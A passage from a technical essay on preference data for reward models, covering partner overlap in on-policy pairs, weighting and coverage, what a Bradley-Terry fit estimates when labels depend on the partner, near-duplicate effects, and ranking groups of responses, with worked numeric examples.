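When one model writes both responses, each is mostly compared with a partner that resembles it. A model that nearly always uses headings will rarely write a response without them, so a developer learns little about how a response would do against a partner that has no headings. Collecting more labels will eventually bring in enough of these partners if they are merely rare, but not if the sampling or pairing rule excludes them.

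### How often each kind of pair occurs

A developer can estimate exposure effects only if every response in the analysis has a nonzero probability of receiving each exposure being compared. This condition is called positivity. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) gives an example in which no non-tertiary hospitals (those without highly specialised care) used a certain programme, so the data contain nothing about how it would work there.

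In preference data, positivity depends on the source of the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs written by the model in training or a recent version of it. (DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.) With on-policy sampling, the partner is a second draw from the same model, so the probability that a response's partner has headings is the share of the model's responses to that prompt that have them.

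If that share is p and the two draws are independent, both responses have headings with probability p², exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither does with probability (1 − p)². In 1,000 pairs, we would expect:

| Share of responses with headings | Both have headings | One has headings | Neither has headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 640 | 320 | 40 |
| 95% | 902.5 | 95 | 2.5 |
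| 99% | 980 | 20 | 0.1 |

Suppose the developer wants to know whether accuracy matters more to annotators when neither response has headings. If 95 per cent of the model's responses have headings, only two or three pairs in 1,000 would have none in either response, and those pairs could help only if their responses differ in accuracy. At 99 per cent, the developer would need about 10,000 pairs to expect one in which neither response has headings.

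These figures apply only if the model uses headings equally often on every prompt. If it always uses them on 95 per cent of prompts and never on the rest, 1,000 pairs will include 50 in which neither response has headings and none in which only one does. Any variation between prompts reduces the number of mixed pairs below 95, so the developer should check how often the model uses headings on each prompt as well as overall.

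### What rare partners do to the weights

Inverse-probability weights can correct an uneven mix of partners, but the estimates become less precise when some partners are rare. Suppose the developer wants win rates against a mix in which half the partners have headings, but the model uses headings in 95 per cent of its responses. Labels from comparisons against partners with headings get a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and labels from the other comparisons get a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10.

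The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. A common formula is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 190. If the model uses headings 99 per cent of the time, the larger weight rises to 50 and the effective sample size falls to about 40.

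The loss is greater if the developer wants headings in half of the responses under study and half of their partners. When the model uses headings in 95 per cent of its responses, a pair in which neither response has headings gets a weight of 100, as much as 361 pairs in which both do. The effective sample size falls to 36, and at 99 per cent it is below 2. *Positivity* (2022) warns that estimated probabilities close to zero can make weighted estimates unstable even if none is exactly zero.

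Sävje proves that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator can still converge to the right answer, though perhaps more slowly, when some exposure probabilities shrink towards zero. The share of units with a probability of exactly zero must also become negligible. When one model writes every response, an exposure it never produces has probability zero for all of them, so this condition fails for that exposure.

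### Rare partners and impossible ones

Ten times as many labels would turn the two or three pairs without headings into about 25. But some exposures cannot occur however many labels are collected. The shortest responses can never meet a shorter partner, just as the longest could never meet a longer one. Sävje gives the example of a person who lives alone and so cannot have two vaccinated people in the household. Sävje sees no solution except to leave such units out of the average, unless researchers are willing to reason about outcomes that could never happen.

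A pairing rule can also exclude possible partners. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. With four responses, this rule keeps only one of the six possible pairs. The two highest-scoring responses are never compared with each other, and the middle two are dropped. Collecting more labels for the selected pairs would not supply the missing comparisons.

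Sampling new sets of four would help only slightly. Two given responses can be the best and worst of a new set only if the other two score between them. When the model's responses are ranked by score, 19 per cent of random pairs are within ten percentile points of each other, compared with only 0.4 per cent of best-against-worst pairs from sets of four.

Other pairing rules favour close contests. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated several ways of pairing 100 items. Their best rule values a pair at p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item wins, so an even contest is worth 0.25 and one that the favourite wins 95 per cent of the time is worth about 0.05. The rule needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. However,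 each simulated item had one true value. If a strong response did unexpectedly badly against a particular weak one, this rule would seldom show annotators that pair.

The settings for generating text also affect which partners a response can meet. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a standard language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. But Li and Khashabi, like many developers, used top-p sampling at 0.9. At each step, the program keeps only the likeliest next words or word fragments that together have 90 per cent of the probability, and drops the rest. Any response that would require a dropped word or fragment has a probability of zero.

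### Overlap in features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a list of features, such as the prompt's topic and the response's accuracy and tone, captures everything that affects the reward. They call this latent sufficiency. They then require positivity only for these features, meaning that every combination of prompt features, first-response features and second-response features must have some chance of appearing. They call this latent positivity. The win probability for an unseen pair then equals the win rate among recorded pairs with the same features.

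This requirement is much weaker than overlap in whole texts, but it is still hard to meet. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of response and more than a million ordered combinations of two. Some kinds are rare, such as answers that are both complete and succinct. If these make up 1 per cent of a model's responses, only one on-policy pair in 10,000 will contain two of them.

Latent sufficiency also gives each response its own reward, which rules out partner effects. To estimate win rates, we could assume only that the label depends in some way on the two responses' lists of features. Under either assumption, the lists must include every important feature. Developers usually have to learn the features from the same data, where the features that matter may be entangled with others.

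Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, whose responses are rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, to test the effect of limited overlap. They created labels from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one-quarter and instruction-following at three-quarters. They trained Bradley-Terry models on datasets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. The test pairs had either the same correlation as the training data or a negative one.

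| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The gap grows from 4.8 points with no correlation in training to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9, so about half of the larger gap would exist without the correlation. The row for 0.6 is the most realistic, since the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Every response had a single true score, so limited overlap is harmful even without partner effects.

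In a second experiment, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each group labelled only its own type of prompt, all three reward models scored below 55 per cent on the opposite combinations of group and prompt type, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy improved as more of the training data came from those combinations.

### How partners change during training

Training makes the model's favoured features more common, so it also changes the partners a response meets. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse REBEL, an algorithm that starts each round from the previous round's model. They show that if the same reward applies in every round, its effect compounds until the model produces only the highest-reward response. For example, if half the responses have headings at first and each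 round triples the odds of using them, 75% have headings after one round and 90% after two.

| Round | Share with headings | One has headings, per 1,000 pairs | Neither has headings, per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 2 | 75% | 375 | 63 |
| 3 | 90% | 180 | 10 |
| 4 | 96% | 69 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 99% | 24 | 0.1 |

Combining all five rounds would give 324 pairs without headings, but 250 of them come from round 1. The model may also have been less accurate then, so a developer could mistake the effect of accuracy for the effect of headings, as with length earlier.

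Kim and colleagues prevent the collapse by measuring every update against the original model. In the example, the share with headings would then stop at 75 per cent. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval peaked at 43.8 per cent in round 3 and fell to 42.9 per cent by round 5. A version with a correction for compounding was still improving in round 5, when it reached 44.1 per cent.

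Despite this narrowing, new on-policy responses can make training much more efficient. Kim and colleagues explain this through coverage, which compares how much features vary in responses from the target (the model that training aims for) and in responses from the model supplying the data. If a share p of responses has a yes-or-no feature, its variance is p(1 − p). If half the target's responses have headings and 95 per cent of the current model's do, the ratio is 0.25/0.0475, or 5.3, and a lower ratio is better. Weighting reduced 1,000 labels to 190 by the same factor. As the current model approaches the target, the ratio approaches 1, even if the target almost always uses headings.

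Kim and colleagues prove that training can require fewer labels with new responses each round than with the initial model's responses alone. Let C be the worst coverage ratio that training might face, R a limit on the size of the model's parameters, and ε the error the developer will accept. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, learning from the initial model's responses alone can require C/ε² labels, while the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε) is enough with new responses each round. If C is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give 1 million and about 46,000 labels. In the Llama experiment, three rounds of on-policy DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4 per cent, compared with 41.3 for three passes over a fixed dataset. The proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show whether narrower data would hide a partner effect.

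Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse old labels, weighting each pair by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one. The weight is the product of the two responses' probability ratios. Suppose the old model used headings half the time and the new one uses them 95 per cent of the time. With weights based on headings alone, 1,000 old pairs are worth about 305 pairs from the new model. If the two rates were swapped, they would be worth only 36. Weighting therefore works much better for narrowing a varied dataset than for broadening a narrow one.

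Their limit on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. To keep the weights stable, they raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. The full method raised the win rate of a small summarisation model from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model. But the method also changed the penalty that keeps the new model close to an earlier one, and much of the improvement may have come from that change. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6 per cent and the new penalty alone scored 67.5 per cent. Adding the reweighted reward model raised the score to 68.6 per cent with two stages of training and 71.7 per cent with three.

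### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two quantities that determine how well a Bradley-Terry model learns to rank responses. The margin is the difference between two responses' true scores. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons can distinguish between scoring rules that would disagree on the test responses. For each pair of rules, we take the average squared difference between the score gaps they give to the training pairs. We then divide it by how much the difference between the two rules' scores varies across test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the lowest of these ratios.

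If the candidate rules differ only in the bonus they give to headings, connectivity is

2p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)],

where p is the share of training responses with headings and q is the share of test responses. The numerator is the frequency of mixed pairs. When half the test responses have headings, connectivity is 2 if half the training responses do, 0.38 if 95 per cent do, and 0.08 if 99 per cent do. If 99 per cent of both have headings, it is 2 again. On-policy labels can therefore be well suited to scoring the current model's responses and poorly suited to scoring responses from a more varied source.

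When one of the candidate rules is correct, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for any positive k. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as labels accumulate. Small margins are a problem because a small error can reverse the order of two responses. A narrowed model is likely to produce many such pairs, and training on best-against-worst pairs doesn't widen the gaps between the responses it will later have to rank.

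Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity may explain why it did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins. But PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF, though it had about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the test data. Four datasets are too few to show how well connectivity predicts accuracy.

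### Bringing in other partners

The simplest remedy is to add responses from other models, but how the developer combines them matters. Suppose 95 per cent of the trained model's responses have headings and half of the other models' do. For 1,000 pairs:

| Source of the pairs | One has headings | Neither has headings | Trained model's response has headings, partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model only | 95 | 2.5 | 95 |
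| Half from the trained model, half from other models | 298 | 126 | 48 |
| One response from each in every pair | 500 | 25 | 475 |

Li and Khashabi pooled on-policy and off-policy data in equal parts. With one Llama 3.1 model, this gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 29.4 per cent, compared with 27.3 for on-policy data alone and 27.9 for off-policy data alone. On-policy data did better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations. These results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues, because Li and Khashabi took all their on-policy responses from the initial model and did not refresh them during training.

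*AIR* (2025) tested mixed pairs, matching one response from the trained model with each of four responses from other models. Training on these pairs scored 1.38 points higher than using only other models' responses and 2.56 points higher than using only the trained model's responses, with the number of pairs and the distribution of score gaps held fixed. Mixed pairs give the trained model's responses the widest range of partners. But the partners without headings may come mainly from particular models, in which case the developer should record which model wrote each one.

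Making the trained model more random is less promising. Li and Khashabi raised the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. The win rate fell from 26.9 to 26.2 per cent, and the average reward of the responses also fell. Asking the model for varied answers reduced the win rate to 21.4 per cent.

When a feature is rare, the developer can generate many responses and choose which ones to label. If 5 per cent of responses to a prompt have no headings, it takes 40 samples on average to find two, or 200 if the share is 1 per cent. Generating text usually costs much less than paying annotators, so the developer could set the number of pairs of each type in advance, as Li and colleagues recommend for dormitory rooms. However, when a model almost always uses headings, the few responses without them may be unusual in other ways. For example, they may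 be refusals.

Targeted edits avoid that problem, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar favour collecting data through such interventions. Removing headings from a random half of the responses makes headings independent of everything else in the original text. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit if the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one. Their theorem shows that the model fits if the two responses are generated independently, but it does not show that the model fails if they are dependent. The warning matters mainly when the developer uses the fitted scores to predict comparisons other than the one between the edited response and its original. Comparing each version with the same third response would test such a prediction directly.

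If no acceptable design can produce a given partner, the developer could narrow the question by restricting the partner distribution to responses the current model writes, just as Aronow and Samii leave out units that cannot receive an exposure. The results would be enough for choosing between the model's own responses, but they might not hold against another model's responses.

The remaining option is to fill the gap with a model. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) discusses HIV trials that admit only patients with immune-cell counts below a threshold. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment effect varied below the threshold, they could not learn from the trial data how it varied above. A Bradley-Terry reward model fills the same kind of gap by assuming that partner effects are zero. In the wrong-date example, A does better than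 B against an ordinary partner but worse against one with the right date. If the current model never writes the right date, a reward model trained on its responses will predict that A also does better against a partner with the right date. About 105 labels on each of the two missing comparisons would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reversal, but the developer would first have to get a response with the right date from another source.

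## What does a Bradley-Terry reward fit estimate when labels depend on the partner?

A Bradley-Terry fit returns scores even when no set of scores could reproduce the labels. With unlimited labels, the fitted scores correctly predict each response's total wins over the pairs that annotators saw, but they can be badly wrong about individual pairs. If the developer draws both responses independently from the same source, the scores rank responses by their win rate against that source. Under other designs, a score difference may not correspond to any partner-averaged effect.

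### Matching total wins

Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded result. Suppose response i beats j with probability p and the current scores predict q. The average push on i's score from this pair is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. Training stops when the pushes from all of a response's partners cancel:

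Σ ρ(i, j) × p(i, j) = Σ ρ(i, j) × σ(r(i) − r(j)), summed over partners j, for every response i.

Here ρ(i, j) is the share of labels that compare i with j. The equation sets i's actual wins, on the left, equal to its predicted wins, on the right. It is the first-order condition for minimizing the training loss. If chains of comparisons connect all the responses and no win probability is 0 or 1, exactly one set of scores satisfies it, up to a constant added to all of them.

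In the example that failed the cycle test, the fitted scores are 1.18 for A, 0.92 for B and 0 for C when the three pairs are equally common.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 56.5% |
| A over C | 60.0% | 76.6% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 71.5% |

In 100 comparisons with each of the other two responses, A wins 73.1 + 60.0 = 133.1 times, and the fit predicts 56.5 + 76.6 = 133.1. The fit also matches the total wins for B and C, but its prediction for every pair is off by 16.6 percentage points. The errors are the same size because each response's two errors must cancel in its total. If annotators compared A with C twice as often as the other pairs, the error on that pair would be half the size of the other two. In a loop of three, the fit is therefore least accurate on the pair compared least often.

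For a given design, the scores depend on the labels only through these totals. Labels that followed the right-hand column exactly would be separable and would produce the same scores, so the scores alone can't show which column describes the annotators. Fang and colleagues report that, for given average win rates, the Bradley-Terry model has the greatest entropy, so it adds as little information as possible about individual pairs beyond what the averages imply.

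### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues describe the same target as a projection. Their measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for an actual win probability p and a predicted one q is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising the average divergence over the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair appears, regardless of which response wins. The rest of the loss comes from randomness in the labels, which no choice of scores can reduce. In the example above, the best scores still lose 0.10 bits per label.

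The projection is exact if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair in the data,

(how often y beats y′) / (how often y′ beats y) = h(y) / h(y′).

The logarithm of h is then the score, so this is separability in another form. Pukdee and colleagues also give a way to guarantee it. If one process generates the winners and another generates the losers, independently of each other given the prompt, the labels are separable and the score of y is

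r(y) = log[p₊(y) / p₋(y)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two processes produce y. A response that makes up 6 per cent of winners and 2 per cent of losers gets a score of log 3, or 1.1.

Drawing two responses independently from one model and asking an annotator to choose between them does not meet this condition. The annotator picks the winner after seeing both, so if a mediocre response won, its partner was probably poor. The labels may still be separable, but independent sampling alone doesn't ensure it.

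Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result in a simulation with 16 items. They made a separable set of win probabilities non-separable without changing its closest Bradley-Terry model. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as it did with separable labels. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 with separable labels. More labels could not remove all of this error because even the closest Bradley-Terry model could not reproduce the non-separable win probabilities.

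### Beating every rival and ranking second

When win probabilities are close to one half, the projection has a simple formula. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Putting this into the first-order condition gives

Σ ρ(i, j) × [ℓ(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j))] = 0 for every response i.

These are the equations for weighted least squares, which finds the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds, with each pair weighted by its frequency. Xing proves that the error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the largest log-odds.

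Xing shows that a Bradley-Terry fit can reverse a ranking. Let e be a small positive number, and suppose the log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, so most annotators prefer A to each of the others. In Xing's account, A is the best response, and the log-odds are uneven because annotators pay more attention to some differences than to others.

With equally common pairs and C's score set to 0, the conditions for A and B are

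2r(A) − r(B) = 2e
2r(B) − r(A) = 4e.

The solution is r(A) = 8e/3 and r(B) = 10e/3, so B ranks first. Its large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. B also ranks first without the approximation. At e = 0.4, where A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 88 per cent of the time, the exact scores are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, as Xing's check of the exact conditions also implies.

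The ranking depends on the design as well. Suppose the B–C pair appears w times as often as each of the other two. The condition for A stays the same, and the condition for B becomes (1 + w)r(B) − r(A) = (5w − 1)e. The scores are then

r(A) = (1 + 7w)e / (1 + 2w)
r(B) = 10we / (1 + 2w).

A ranks first exactly when 1 + 7w is greater than 10w, which means that w is less than one-third.

| Frequency of the B–C pair relative to each other pair | A's score | B's score | Ranks first |
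|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1.71e | 1.43e | A |
| 1/3 | 2.00e | 2.00e | Tie |
| 1 | 2.67e | 3.33e | B |
| 3 | 3.14e | 4.29e | B |

The threshold of one-third holds for small e. At e = 0.4 it rises to 0.54, because the logistic curve flattens at high win rates, so B gains less from its large win. A developer who favours close contests might show each pair in proportion to p(1 − p), the value that one of the pairing rules in the previous section used. The B–C pair would then appear 0.44 times as often as the others, and A would rank first. Showing the three pairs equally often would put B first, with the same responses and annotators.

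### Scores and win rates

Win rates help explain the reversal. At e = 0.4, A wins 59.9 per cent of its comparisons with the other two responses. B wins 40.1 per cent against A and 88.1 per cent against C, an average of 64.1 per cent. B therefore wins more often than A, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores when every pair is equally common and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is its average win rate.

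The proof uses the first-order condition, which makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose each response meets every response in the set once, with a comparison against an identical copy counted as half a win. Every response then faces the same list of partners, and a response with score s has Σ σ(s − r(j)) predicted wins. This sum rises with s, so a response with a higher score has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. The small penalty on large scores that developers often add doesn't change the order.

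Win rates measure how often annotators prefer a response, not how strongly. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its mostly high-income customers, who prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose other content is worth one unit more to 80 per cent of students, and the grant information is worth ten units more to the remaining 20 per cent. On average, the grant information is worth 1.2 units more. But other content wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the fit gives it a reward 1.39 higher.

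Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example with three responses, annotators who want A to rank first can help by choosing C over B, because that lowers B's win rate even though A is not in the comparison.

When some pairs are more common than others, scores and raw win rates can rank responses differently even if the labels are separable, as *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* notes for data with missing pairs. Suppose A scores 1 and is compared only with a partner that scores 3, while B scores 0 and is compared only with a partner that scores −2. A wins 12 per cent of the time and B wins 88 per cent. If annotators also compare the two partners with each other, a Bradley-Terry fit correctly puts A one point ahead of B. Adjusting for partners' strength is the model's main advantage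 over counting wins, but the adjustment relies on separability.

The order can also depend on how the Bradley-Terry score is defined. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* studies scores from a method like rank centrality. Even when every pair is present, these scores can reverse the Borda order of two items whose expected wins differ by a fixed amount. The departure from the model needed for this reversal shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. The smallest departure that the paper's test can reliably detect shrinks at the same rate. In the earlier example with four responses, the projection that Frauen and colleagues define put A slightly ahead of B, but an ordinary fit to equally common pairs would give them the same score because their Borda scores are equal.

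### Near-duplicates

If the ranking follows the average win rate, it depends on which other responses are in the dataset. At e = 0.4, adding an exact copy of B moves A ahead of B into first place. A still wins 59.9 per cent of its comparisons, because it does equally well against B, the copy and C. B wins only half of its comparisons with the copy, so its average falls from 64.1 to 59.4 per cent.

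If labels are separable and large scores aren't penalized, a copy gets the same score as the original and leaves every other score unchanged. Any sensitivity to copies that the penalty doesn't cause therefore comes from partner effects in the labels, whether those effects are present in individual annotators' labels or arise from pooling.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the pooled case, where each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own scores. It calls a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any score. It proves that the standard fit with a penalty on large scores lacks this property.

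Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and there are responses at three of the corners. The response at the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have weights of 0.375 each. If a fourth response is added at a distance of 0.1 from one of those two, the weights of these two neighbors become 0.025 and 0.395, while the remaining weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method's scores then rank responses by their weighted win rate.

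Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. One of the two datasets contained extra near-duplicates. The researchers trained neural networks on numerical representations of the texts, and each response appeared in only one comparison. Adding the near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but the rewards stayed about the same under the weighted method.

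Procaccia and colleagues built the datasets to show that the problem can occur, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is. They note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so neatly by topic. The weighted method still averages over partners, but it replaces the partner distribution the developer happened to collect with an even spread over a chosen space. The result depends on how the developer defines that space and measures distance in it.

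Copies also matter on public leaderboards, which rank whole chatbots. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates developers who submit a clone of their own model. One clone can raise some models by about eight places on average on the Expert, Multiturn and Coding leaderboards, but helps much less on the Text leaderboard. The paper links the large gains partly to closely spaced scores, where a small increase moves a model past several others. These gains are weaker evidence of partner effects than the reversal above, because scores from a limited number of votes are noisy and a second entry may just give the developer another chance at a high rank.

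### Which effect does a score difference measure?

If the developer draws both responses in every pair independently from the same distribution Q, as with two samples from one model, every response faces the same mix of partners. The argument for equally common pairs still works, with Q as the weights. A's score is higher than B's exactly when A has the higher win rate against partners drawn from Q, so the score difference has the same sign as the partner-averaged effect of replacing B with A.

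For small log-odds, we can also say what its size means. The weighted least-squares solution is

r(A) − r(B) ≈ Σ Q(C) × [ℓ(A, C) − ℓ(B, C)], summed over all partners C.

The difference between A's and B's scores is A's log-odds advantage over B, averaged over the partner distribution. In Xing's example, A's advantage is e when the partner is a copy of A or B, and −4e when the partner is C. The average is (e + e − 4e)/3 = −2e/3, which matches the difference between A's score of 8e/3 and B's score of 10e/3. A therefore scores lower than B, even though A wins when the two are compared directly.

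This interpretation fails when the pairing rule gives responses different partners. The earlier example in which A does better than B against C, but worse against D, provides an extreme case. Suppose annotators compare A only with C, B only with D, and C with D, which they split evenly. These comparisons form a chain with no loop, so the fit reproduces all three win rates perfectly:

r(A) − r(B) = ℓ(A, C) + ℓ(C, D) − ℓ(B, D) = 1.39 + 0 − 0.62 = 0.77.

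If annotators instead compare A only with D and B only with C, the difference is −0.20 + 0 − 0.41 = −0.61. Both fits are perfect, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. Neither difference is an average of A's advantage over B against a common partner, because annotators never compare both responses with the same partner.

The result also depends on a comparison that involves neither A nor B. If C beat D with log-odds of 1 instead of 0, A's lead in the first design would rise from 0.77 to 1.77, even though annotators' opinions of A and B had not changed. A developer could therefore get a score difference with no simple causal meaning by pairing each response from the trained model with one from another model, or the best of several responses with the worst.

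### Neural reward models

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every prompt and response, rather than estimating a separate score for each response. The theorem of Pukdee and colleagues still applies, but the fit is now the closest model the network can represent, and training may not find it exactly.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the first-order condition also changes, and training matches predicted to actual wins for each feature instead of each response. Suppose one feature is whether the response has headings. Then, among all the pairs in which exactly one response has headings, the predicted number of wins for responses with headings must equal the actual number. The predictions for any particular response can be wrong as long as the errors cancel across the dataset. The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues no longer guarantees the order, because training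 can't set each response's score independently.

Sharing parameters across prompts can create a loop of comparisons even when no single prompt has one. Suppose each prompt has only two responses, and one-third of prompts compare a table with a list, one-third a table with prose, and one-third a list with prose. Tables beat lists 60 per cent of the time and prose 60 per cent of the time, and lists beat prose 88 per cent of the time. A model with separate scores for each prompt could match all these win rates. A model with one bonus for each format has the same problem as in Xing's example, and gives tables 0.98, lists 1.11 and prose 0. It scores lists above tables on every prompt, even though most annotators who compared the two preferred the table.

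A more flexible reward model could hide this conflict without resolving it. If the table–list prompts were mostly about travel and the list–prose prompts mostly about cooking, a large network could learn different format bonuses for each topic and fit all the win rates. A difference caused by the partner would then appear as an effect of topic. Held-out data with the same mix of prompts and pairs would not reveal the mistake, because the network would predict those labels well too.

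Giving every response its own score would avoid sharing parameters, but these scores can't be learned when each response appears in only one comparison. Fang and colleagues explain that a response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score, because a higher score always makes the data more probable. With one label per pair, this would apply to every winner. A reward model also needs shared parameters to score new responses, so a developer can't remove the projection by switching to separate scores.

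### Is the projection good enough for ranking?

The best argument for using the fit anyway is that real departures from separability look small. Xing found that the best-fitting scores lose only about 0.0013 bits per vote on the Chatbot Arena data, after an allowance for noise. The loss in the first example of this section was about 75 times as large. The fit also gives the right ranking if the developer's goal is a high win rate against the responses in the data and both responses in each pair came from the same source.

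The average loss is a poor guide to close contests, though. Xing shows that, for small log-odds, the loss in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats) is about one-eighth of the mean squared cyclic remainder, the part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce. Because the remainder is squared, a small one adds very little to the loss, but it can still change the order of two similar responses. In Xing's reversal example, the loss is about 0.0013 bits when e = 0.05. A would then beat B and C 51 per cent of the time each, and B would beat C 56 per cent of the time, but B would still rank first in the fit.

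The same formula lets us estimate how large a lead such a loss could reverse. If the remainder has the same size for every pair, a loss of 0.0013 bits implies a remainder of 0.085 in log-odds, which can reverse only leads smaller than 52 to 48. If the whole loss came from a single loop of three chatbots among 74 equally common pairs, the remainder in that loop would be 0.42, enough to reverse a lead of 60 to 40. The Arena result therefore supports the defence for chatbots that differ clearly in strength, but it doesn't rule out a few serious reversals. It also concerns whole chatbots, not individual responses.

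Replacing the logistic curve wouldn't solve the problem. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between updating the scores and learning the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities, requiring only that the curve never falls. This can correct errors in the shape of the curve. But, as in the wrong-date example, no such curve can reproduce a reversal like the one in Xing's example, where A beats B but B does better than A against C.

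In RLHF, reinforcement learning responds to the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. In the first example, the fit ranks A and C correctly but predicts that A beats C 77 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent. The predicted log-odds lead for A is nearly three times the lead in annotators' choices.

When the order of two particular responses matters, the developer can ask annotators to compare them directly. About 200 labels would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60 to 40 preference. If the direct result contradicts the scores, the developer has to decide whether the goal is to beat that one alternative or to win more often against the whole set of partners.

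## What changes when annotators rank a group or pick the best of K?

When an annotator sees K responses at once, each response has K − 1 partners instead of one. Any one response can also change how the annotator compares two others, which can't happen when only two are shown. Developers who split a ranking into pairs usually assume this doesn't happen. Machine judges often violate that assumption, though the effect was small in several tests. Rankings also provide information about differences between annotators that separate pairs cannot.

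### Four effects within a group

Hudgens and Halloran's framework for vaccine trials suits this setting because it assumes partial interference, which occurs within groups but not between them. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, makes this assumption about villages. In preference data, the group is the set of responses an annotator sees together. As with pairs, the assumption fails if the annotator carries a standard over from one group to the next.

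Halloran describes trials that randomise twice, first assigning whole groups to a policy and then assigning individuals within them. A developer could likewise give each response headings with a probability of 25 per cent in some groups and 75 per cent in others. Suppose each group has four responses, otherwise equally good, and annotators are 2.7 times as likely to pick a response with headings as one without. The chance that a response is the annotator's favourite is then:

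| | Groups at 25% | Groups at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Response with headings | 40% | 29% |
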